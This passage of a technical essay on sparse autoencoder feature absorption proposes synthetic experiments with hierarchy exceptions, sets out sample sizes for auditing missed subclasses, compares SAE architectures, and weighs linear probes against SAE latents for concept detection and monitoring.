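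No one appears to have published an experiment with SAEs trained on a hierarchy with either kind of exception. The toy hierarchies in *Feature Hedging* and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) have no exceptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso came closer in *Sparse but Wrong* by studying negatively correlated features, but those features did not form a class with subclasses. *DERELAB* (2026) builds hierarchies in which one node blocks inheritance and its siblings don't, but uses them to test language models' answers.

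The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are only a starting point. "Bird" is present on 20 per cent of inputs. Sparrows, robins, penguins and bats are each present on 2 per cent, always together with "bird", and the other 12 per cent contain birds with no feature of their own. Two changes create the exceptions:

- **Property exception:** "flies" is never present with a penguin, but is present on 90 per cent of inputs with any other member of the class. It is also present on 5 per cent of inputs without a bird, for aeroplanes and the like.
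- **Weak membership:** when "bat" is present, "bird" has a strength of 0.3 instead of 1.

Both are easy to program. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the guide to the software behind SynthSAEBench, includes a sample function that sets one feature to zero whenever another is present. Using it to set "flies" to zero when "penguin" is present creates the property exception. A similar function can multiply "bird" by 0.3 when "bat" is present. It has to run after the software applies the hierarchy, or the weaker parent may also weaken "bat".

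The table gives the verdict that a sound test should reach when a latent stays off on most inputs of each kind.

| Input | Strength of "bird" | "flies" present | Verdict if the "bird" latent is off | Verdict if the "flies" latent is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 1 | usually | missed subclass | missed subclass |
| penguin | 1 | never | missed subclass | correct |
| bat | 0.3 | usually | weak membership | missed subclass |

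The value 0.3 is arbitrary, so repeating the experiment with strengths from 0.1 to 1 would show where the verdict changes. Weak features are also hard to distinguish from the interference that overlapping directions cause. In SynthSAEBench, F1 fell in every design when feature strengths varied widely.

"Flies" should not match "bird" too closely, because the test depends on a probe trained without penguins. If "flies" were present on every bird except penguins and on nothing else, the probe could not distinguish the two features and might weight them equally. An ordinary bird would then score 2, a non-bird 0 and a penguin 1, on the boundary halfway between them. The probe might classify penguins as non-birds, and the test would then overlook a "bird" latent that misses them. Including flightless birds and flying non-birds in the training data makes the probe rely on "bird". For a real language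 model, the probe's training texts should likewise include ostriches and aeroplanes.

Before using trained SAEs, we can run the test on SAEs built by hand. On Chanin's oracle, the test should report no missed subclasses. On a version with the absorbed code for penguins, it should report penguins as missed and identify the "penguin" latent as the cause. Repeating this with different classes shows how often the test raises false alarms and how often it overlooks gaps. This checks every step except the last, in which the auditor removes a latent and measures the model's answer, because artificial activations don't feed into a language model.

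For trained SAEs, three settings matter most:

- **Child frequency**, for example 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 per cent of inputs, because the saving from absorption grows with it.
- **Width**, from far fewer latents than features to somewhat more. At least three widths are needed, because Peng and colleagues found cases where recovery of a parent feature first fell and then rose again as SAEs grew.
- **L0**, below, at and above the true average number of features.

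Five seeds, four frequencies, three widths and three values of L0 require 180 training runs. A SynthSAEBench run takes 15 to 20 minutes on one powerful GPU, so the grid would take roughly 45 to 60 hours. The grid should also include a control in which "flies" is present on 81 per cent of all birds, penguins included. This keeps the overall rate of "flies" the same as before (0.81 × 20 = 0.90 × 18 = 16.2 per cent of inputs), so any difference in the results comes from the exception.

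Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, shows why such controls matter. The experiment varied how many of 128 feature pairs were parent and child, but making a feature a child also reduced its frequency from 1 in 32 inputs to 1 in 1,024. Plascencia points out that the experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from that of rarity.

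In the same study, none of 200 SAEs merged a parent and child, but none recovered the true features either, so the lack of merging is not good evidence that they avoided absorption. Their reconstructions were almost perfect, yet the decoder direction closest to a typical true feature had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.5 to 0.7. An auditor should therefore confirm that an SAE has a recognisable "bird" latent before checking which birds that latent misses.

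### How many texts are enough

If a latent misses a share r of the texts about a subclass, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent texts is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.05 and n = 60, the chance is 0.046. So 60 penguin texts without a miss are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a miss rate of almost 5 per cent.

| Texts without a miss | Highest miss rate still compatible (%) |
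|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1.0 |

Ten texts are plenty to rule out a latent that never fires on penguins. The larger numbers are needed to detect partial gaps, such as a latent that misses penguins only in texts about zoos. These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. If an auditor makes 60 texts from 12 templates and the latent always behaves the same way within a template, there are only 12 independent observations, and a miss rate of 22 per cent is still possible.

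Random text is a poor source of examples of rare subclasses. If a subclass makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, 1,000 random inputs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires about 3,000 inputs, and collecting 60 cases requires about 60,000. Using texts written or selected for the subclass avoids this problem.

Real latents also miss some texts about every subclass, so the auditor has to decide how many misses indicate a real gap. Suppose the "bird" latent normally misses 3 per cent of texts, and we test 50 subclasses with 60 texts each. A single subclass with no real gap has a 3.4 per cent chance of five or more misses. But across 50 such subclasses, the chance that at least one reaches five misses is 82 per cent.

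The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, so a latent fails on a subclass only if it misses at least eight of the 60 texts. A latent that misses 95 per cent of penguin texts still fails easily, with about 57 misses. If the true miss rate for a subclass is 20 per cent, the test would detect the gap 93 per cent of the time. At a true rate of 10 per cent, it would do so only about a quarter of the time, so an auditor who cares about gaps of that size needs more texts for each subclass.

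With the correction, tests based on shuffled data also need more shuffles. *HiPACE* compared real word families with 500 randomly assembled sets of families, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. That was low enough for its two main results, but testing 50 subclasses requires a threshold of 0.001 and therefore at least 999 shuffles.

To judge one SAE, the auditor can keep it fixed and repeat the sampling of texts and the training of the probe. A claim about a type of SAE requires training several with different seeds, and testing 60 texts on each of five SAEs does not provide 300 independent observations. If none of the five misses penguins, up to 45 per cent of SAEs trained the same way could still miss them. Plascencia found no merges and reports the same kind of upper limit, 13.9 per cent for the 20 runs at one setting and 1.5 per cent for all 200 runs. The lower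 figure is calculated by assuming the same chance of a merge at every setting, so Plascencia offers it only as a description.

### Wording the verdict

A verdict should state what the auditor tested and the smallest gap the test could have found. For the example above, it could read, "We found no missed subclass among these 50 kinds of bird, with 60 texts each, in this SAE. The test may not have detected gaps affecting fewer than about 20 per cent of a subclass's texts." If the probe rejected some subclasses, the verdict should list them as undecided and not count them among the 50.

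When the test finds a gap, the verdict should also include the numbers: "The latent missed penguins in 57 of 60 texts, and the probe detected a bird in 55 of those 57." An auditor should never call a latent "complete", however many subclasses it passes, because it could still miss one that hasn't been tested.

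## Dictionary designs and repairs that keep the general latent

If a "bird" latent misses penguins, researchers can train a different kind of SAE or work around the gap in the existing one. A new design should make the "bird" latent fire on every kind of bird and still allow a latent for a property such as "flies" to stay off for penguins. Most designs aim at the first requirement, and some do so in a way that conflicts with the second.

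### Training the general latent to work alone

Absorption requires a specific latent that supplies d(bird) in place of the "bird" latent. A Matryoshka SAE leaves such specific latents out of some reconstructions during training. It keeps its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each input several times, first with only the earliest latents and then with larger and larger sets that include them. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. The blog post *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a latent for female words that stopped firing on the name "Lily" once "Lily" had its own latent. If the smallest set contains no "Lily" latent, the general latent has to fire on "Lily".

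In the toy model, 5 per cent of inputs contain a penguin. Suppose the smallest set contains "bird" but not "penguin". If "bird" fires on penguins, the set's reconstruction lacks only d(penguin), and its average error is 0.05. If "bird" stays off, the reconstruction also lacks d(bird), and the error doubles to 0.10. This increase penalises absorption, although absorption would still save an active latent in the full dictionary.

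*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE's latents were arranged in five nested sets, the smallest containing 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 72 for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

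The protection covers a general latent only against latents outside its own set. If "bird" and "sparrow" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction can use both, and "sparrow" can still absorb the bird direction. Common subclasses are the most likely to have a latent that early. This may partly explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs on first letters in Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2 small.

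The small inner sets are also prone to hedging because they lack latents for most features. Suppose a general latent mixes in 0.1 units of each of its three subclasses, which never occur together. Each subclass's latent then has to subtract the other two, so the decoder directions of any two subclasses have a cosine similarity of about −0.2 instead of 0. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained Matryoshka SAEs on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts and found negative overlaps of this kind between siblings, though the SAEs did separate parents from children.

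Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and exempt some general latents from the sparsity limit. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, selected the latents in its smallest set that mattered most to the model's next-word predictions, froze the encoder directions of these latents and retrained everything else. After seven cycles, 197 latents remained as a "core". SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, although automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values. Finding the core takes several full training runs. Also, because the encoder directions are frozen, if "bird" already subtracts d(penguin) when it enters the core, every later SAE will have the same gap.

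Other methods change the penalty but not the structure. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and vary the strength of the sparsity penalty by group, so that broad features get a different penalty from narrow ones. *C²R* adds a term that rewards consistency across samples. None of the designs so far links one latent's firing to another's, so the "flies" latent can stay off for penguins.

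### Choosing latents one after another

An ordinary SAE scores all its latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE works in steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction extends furthest along the input vector.
2. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the input.
3. Repeat with what remains.

Suppose the dictionary contains d(bird) and d(penguin), and a penguin's vector is d(bird) + 0.8·d(penguin). The first step picks the bird latent and leaves 0.8·d(penguin), so the second step picks the penguin latent. Both latents fire, as they should. This explains how the design could recover the artificial hierarchy in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

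But training can still learn a merged latent that points along the whole penguin vector. That vector has length 1.28, so the encoder picks the merged latent over "bird" in the first step. This leaves no remainder, so "bird" never fires for penguins. Picking the best single match at each step favours merged latents whenever the dictionary has them.

Results on GPT-2 small fit this worry. Cao and colleagues found that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than the other designs they tested but had significantly more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. The poor F1 of Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench is also consistent with the worry. The main real-model results in *From Flat to Hierarchical* come from image models, where the design explained more variance than its rivals at the same L0 in all four cases. The paper presents the design as a tool for studying hierarchical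 features and does not claim it is a better SAE in general.

Each extra step can only lower the error, so users can change the number of active latents after training. Property exceptions are also possible, because the "flies" latent fires only if some of the flight component remains in the vector at its step.

### Letting a child fire only with its parent

Hierarchical designs build the is-a link into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives every top-level latent a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active, and it activates a single sublatent. The design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which the vector for "penguin" is the vector for "bird" plus a vector for what distinguishes penguins from other birds.

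These SAEs were trained on a billion Gemma 2 2B activation vectors from Wikipedia articles in many languages. They reconstructed activations considerably better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. Some of that gain probably comes from extra active latents, since each of the 32 active top-level latents can also have an active sublatent. First-letter absorption was also lower and grew more slowly with width.

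They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of an English sentence with those at the end of its French translation. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 16 (nothing in common), the difference was 8.4, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. General latents therefore covered both languages somewhat more often.

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues applies the same rule within one dictionary, where each latent below the first layer has one parent. The loss adds the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, an algorithm periodically moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues release the remaining inactive latents from their parents. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Cao and colleagues still list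 inactive latents as a weakness and suggest a softer gate for future work.

Under hard gating, absorption hurts reconstruction. If "bird" stays off for a penguin, "penguin" can't fire either, and the SAE loses the whole vector. Hard gating therefore ensures that "bird" fires whenever a latent placed under it fires, but it doesn't guarantee that "bird" fires for every bird.

First, the SAE can represent penguins with a latent elsewhere in the tree, such as a free-standing "penguin" or "Antarctica" latent, which can absorb d(bird) as in an ordinary SAE. Second, the gate opens as soon as the parent's activation exceeds zero. "Bird" could fire at 0.01 while "penguin" supplied the other 0.99 units of d(bird), which satisfies the rule but means that a filter with a threshold of 0.5 misses penguins. The loss discourages this by counting errors for the upper layers. These errors have full weight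 in a Tree SAE but only a tenth of the normal weight in the design of Muchane and colleagues, so we expect more of this soft absorption there.

### What a tree does to exceptions

A gate is a strict link, like the ones that Etherington and others added to inheritance networks for class membership. It suits "penguins are birds". For "birds fly", the result depends on where the "flies" latent sits:

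| Position of "flies" | On penguins | On bats and aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| above "bird" | forced on whenever "penguin" fires | free to fire |
| below "bird" | can stay off | forced off, because "bird" is off |
| in a separate branch | can stay off | free to fire |

Only the separate branch handles both columns. If "flies" sits above "bird", every child below it inherits flight, and no exception is possible. If it sits below "bird", the SAE needs another latent for the flight of bats and aeroplanes. In the design of Muchane and colleagues, "flies" and "sparrow" also couldn't both be active under "bird", since only one sublatent can be active at a time.

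A "penguin" sublatent can partly handle the exception through its decoder, by subtracting d(flies) from the reconstruction while its parent stays active. The reconstruction is then correct, but the list of active latents still includes one for flying animals.

A tree also allows only one parent. If "penguin" sits under "bird", it can't also sit under "sea animal", so the gate protects "bird" from absorption but not "sea animal". The L1 penalty used earlier falls from 3 to 2.41 when "penguin" absorbs "sea animal". Real latents often seem to need several parents. For example, Shen and colleagues found a latent for appellants in lawsuits that had three.

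Zhang and colleagues describe absorption as an overlap between two of the model's concepts, neither of which contains the other. If they are right, gating the specific concept by the general one would turn it off on inputs where it applies but the general concept doesn't.

Training assigns the parents, and it cannot distinguish a kind from a property or a topic. This makes it hard in practice to gate only true kinds and leave properties free, though a designer could do so in principle. Muchane et al. report a "Bay Area" latent with a sublatent for Stanford. The grouping is sensible, but Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area. Cao et al. and Grandien et al. also found that some parents or children have no recognisable meaning.

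Human labels can set the top level of the hierarchy. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts from labelled concepts in image models and uses a gated SAE to discover two further levels, such as "apple" and "red apple". When a user marks a subconcept as present, the resulting model can mark its parent as present too. On artificial kitchen scenes, predictions of the discovered concepts reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.80 at the first level and 0.79 at the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages exclude discovered concepts that had no good match among the known ones, so they reflect the quality of the matches more than coverage.

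Two other designs learn links between whole dictionaries. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) jointly train a series of SAEs and the parent-child links between their latents. *SAE++* (2026), built for models that handle both images and text, uses a further SAE at each level to assign lower-level concepts to higher-level ones. Because that assignment is a sparse code, a concept could in principle have several parents, which would represent penguins better than a tree would.

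### Groups with several dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA allows a concept to have several directions instead of one. The version they tested on GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six coordinates and keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall activation on each input. A group can stay active while its coordinates show which member of the class is present.

These coordinates can be negative, unlike the activations of an ordinary latent. A "bird" group could therefore be active for both sparrows and penguins, with a flight coordinate that is positive for sparrows and negative for penguins. That would meet both requirements, but nobody has tested SASA on properties with exceptions.

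SASA's groups did carry more information about members. For each of ten concept families, such as weekdays and animals, Dalili and Mahdavi used one group's coordinates to predict which member a text mentioned. Accuracy was 86.2 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for up to six latents from the best standard SAE. However, replacing the model's activations with SASA's reconstructions preserved 98.7 per cent of the model's predictive performance, compared with at least 99.6 per cent for the standard designs. Groups were also harder to describe in words, with an automated interpretability score of 83.2 per cent, against 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the standard designs.

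| Design | Does the general latent fire on every subclass? | Can a property have exceptions? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | more often, but unprotected within its own set | yes | slower training, slightly worse reconstruction, hedging |
| Matching Pursuit | only if no merged latent beats it | yes | much absorption in GPT-2 small |
| Muchane and colleagues | for its own sublatents, perhaps faintly | only outside the branch or through the decoder | one sublatent at a time, groupings that are not is-a |
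| Tree SAE | for its own children, perhaps faintly | only outside the branch or through the decoder | inactive latents, some meaningless parents |
| SASA | more often, with the group as the unit | yes, in principle | worse reconstruction, harder to label |

None of these designs makes the test for missed subclasses unnecessary.

### Repairs without retraining

An auditor who has to keep the existing SAE can change how they read it. The simplest repair is to treat several latents as one detector that fires when any of them does. For example, combining the "bird" and "penguin" latents gives a detector that also fires on the penguins the "bird" latent misses.

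The drawback is that false alarms add up. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs mention a bird, and the auditor adds 20 specific latents that each fire wrongly on a different 0.1 per cent of the remaining inputs. Together they produce about two false alarms for every input that does mention a bird, and precision falls to about a third.

A better method is to add up what each latent contributes along the probe direction p, the quantity that Chanin and colleagues used to diagnose absorption:

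score = Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·p)

where the sum runs over the general latent and the specific latents that the auditor has confirmed as absorbing it. The table applies this score to the toy model with p = d(bird). In the last row, a text about the Pittsburgh Penguins contains the penguin feature at a strength of 0.3 and no bird feature.

| Input | "bird" latent | "penguin" latent | Does either fire? | Summed score | Probe on the activation |
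|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | 1 | 0 | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| penguin, fully absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| penguin, partly absorbed | 0.22 | 1.27 | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| hockey team | 0 | 0.42 | yes (wrong) | 0.30 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the summed score classifies all four inputs correctly. It also corrects for partial absorption, which a detector based on the strength of the "bird" latent would miss. However, a hockey text that activated the penguin feature at full strength would score 1.00, a false positive, because the "penguin" latent adds d(bird) whether or not the model represents a bird.

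As the auditor includes more latents, this score approaches the projection of the SAE's whole reconstruction onto p, apart from a constant. The score is then a linear probe applied to a slightly inaccurate copy of the activation. Unless the auditor needs to know which latents contributed, it is better to apply the probe to the activation itself.

When labels are scarce, the general latent's decoder direction can again replace the probe. Writing this direction into the encoder as well would make "bird" fire on penguins again, which is harmless if the latent is used only for detection. But the "penguin" latent still adds d(bird), so the reconstruction would contain it twice, and experiments that feed the reconstruction back into the model would exaggerate how strongly the model represents penguins as birds.

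### SAE latents and probes as classifiers

Practical comparisons support probes, as does the toy model. In the comparison most relevant to a "harmful request" latent, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*) trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of data not seen in training. A linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single latent could not fit even the training set. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

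A general latent that misses some subclasses would produce this pattern, and so would an SAE with no latent for harmful intent. The comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that such latents make poor monitors but not how much of the problem is due to absorption.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 data sets under harder conditions that might favour SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or a change in the data between training and testing. The SAE-based classifiers won on some data sets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

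Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept these results but argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Someone who can label harmful requests already knows the concept and can train a probe, whereas an SAE can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to label. Martin-Linares and Ling similarly conclude from SAEBench that simple classifiers on raw activations often match or beat SAE latents where labels exist, and that the clearest advantage of SAEs is discovery without labels.

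Better SAE designs may narrow the difference. SASA's groups identify members accurately, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from using single latents rather than groups. But Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with other SAEs, not with a probe on the activations, so their result does not overturn the earlier ones.

A probe trained only on openly violent requests may also miss a friendly message from someone trying to find an ex-partner who has fled. But an auditor can add such messages to the training set and refit the probe in seconds, while an SAE that misses a subclass may still miss it after being completely retrained.

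### Choosing by purpose

- **Exploring.** Use an SAE, preferably a Matryoshka SAE if one exists for the layer, and treat each label as a hypothesis about what the latent covers. A Tree SAE makes related latents easier to browse, but its links also need checking. Before concluding that the model lacks a concept in some context, look at the texts where the latent is silent and the activation still extends along its decoder direction.
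- **Steering.** Adding a concept is the easier case, because the decoder direction of an absorbed "bird" latent still points towards birds. To remove a concept, subtract its direction from the activation instead of switching off the latent, which changes nothing on penguins. For concepts with several dimensions, a whole group may work better. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation that lay in a SASA group for months, and the probability of a month name as the next word fell from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Adding the group's direction at double strength to other prompts raised that probability from 5.6 to 78.7 per cent. An edit should pass a test on every important subclass, since an average effect can hide one that it leaves unchanged.
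- **Monitoring.** Use a linear probe trained on as many known subclasses as possible, and test it on subclasses left out of training. The SAE can still help by suggesting kinds of harmful request that the training set lacks. If only latents are available, use the summed score of a tested group and report recall for each subclass, together with the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic.
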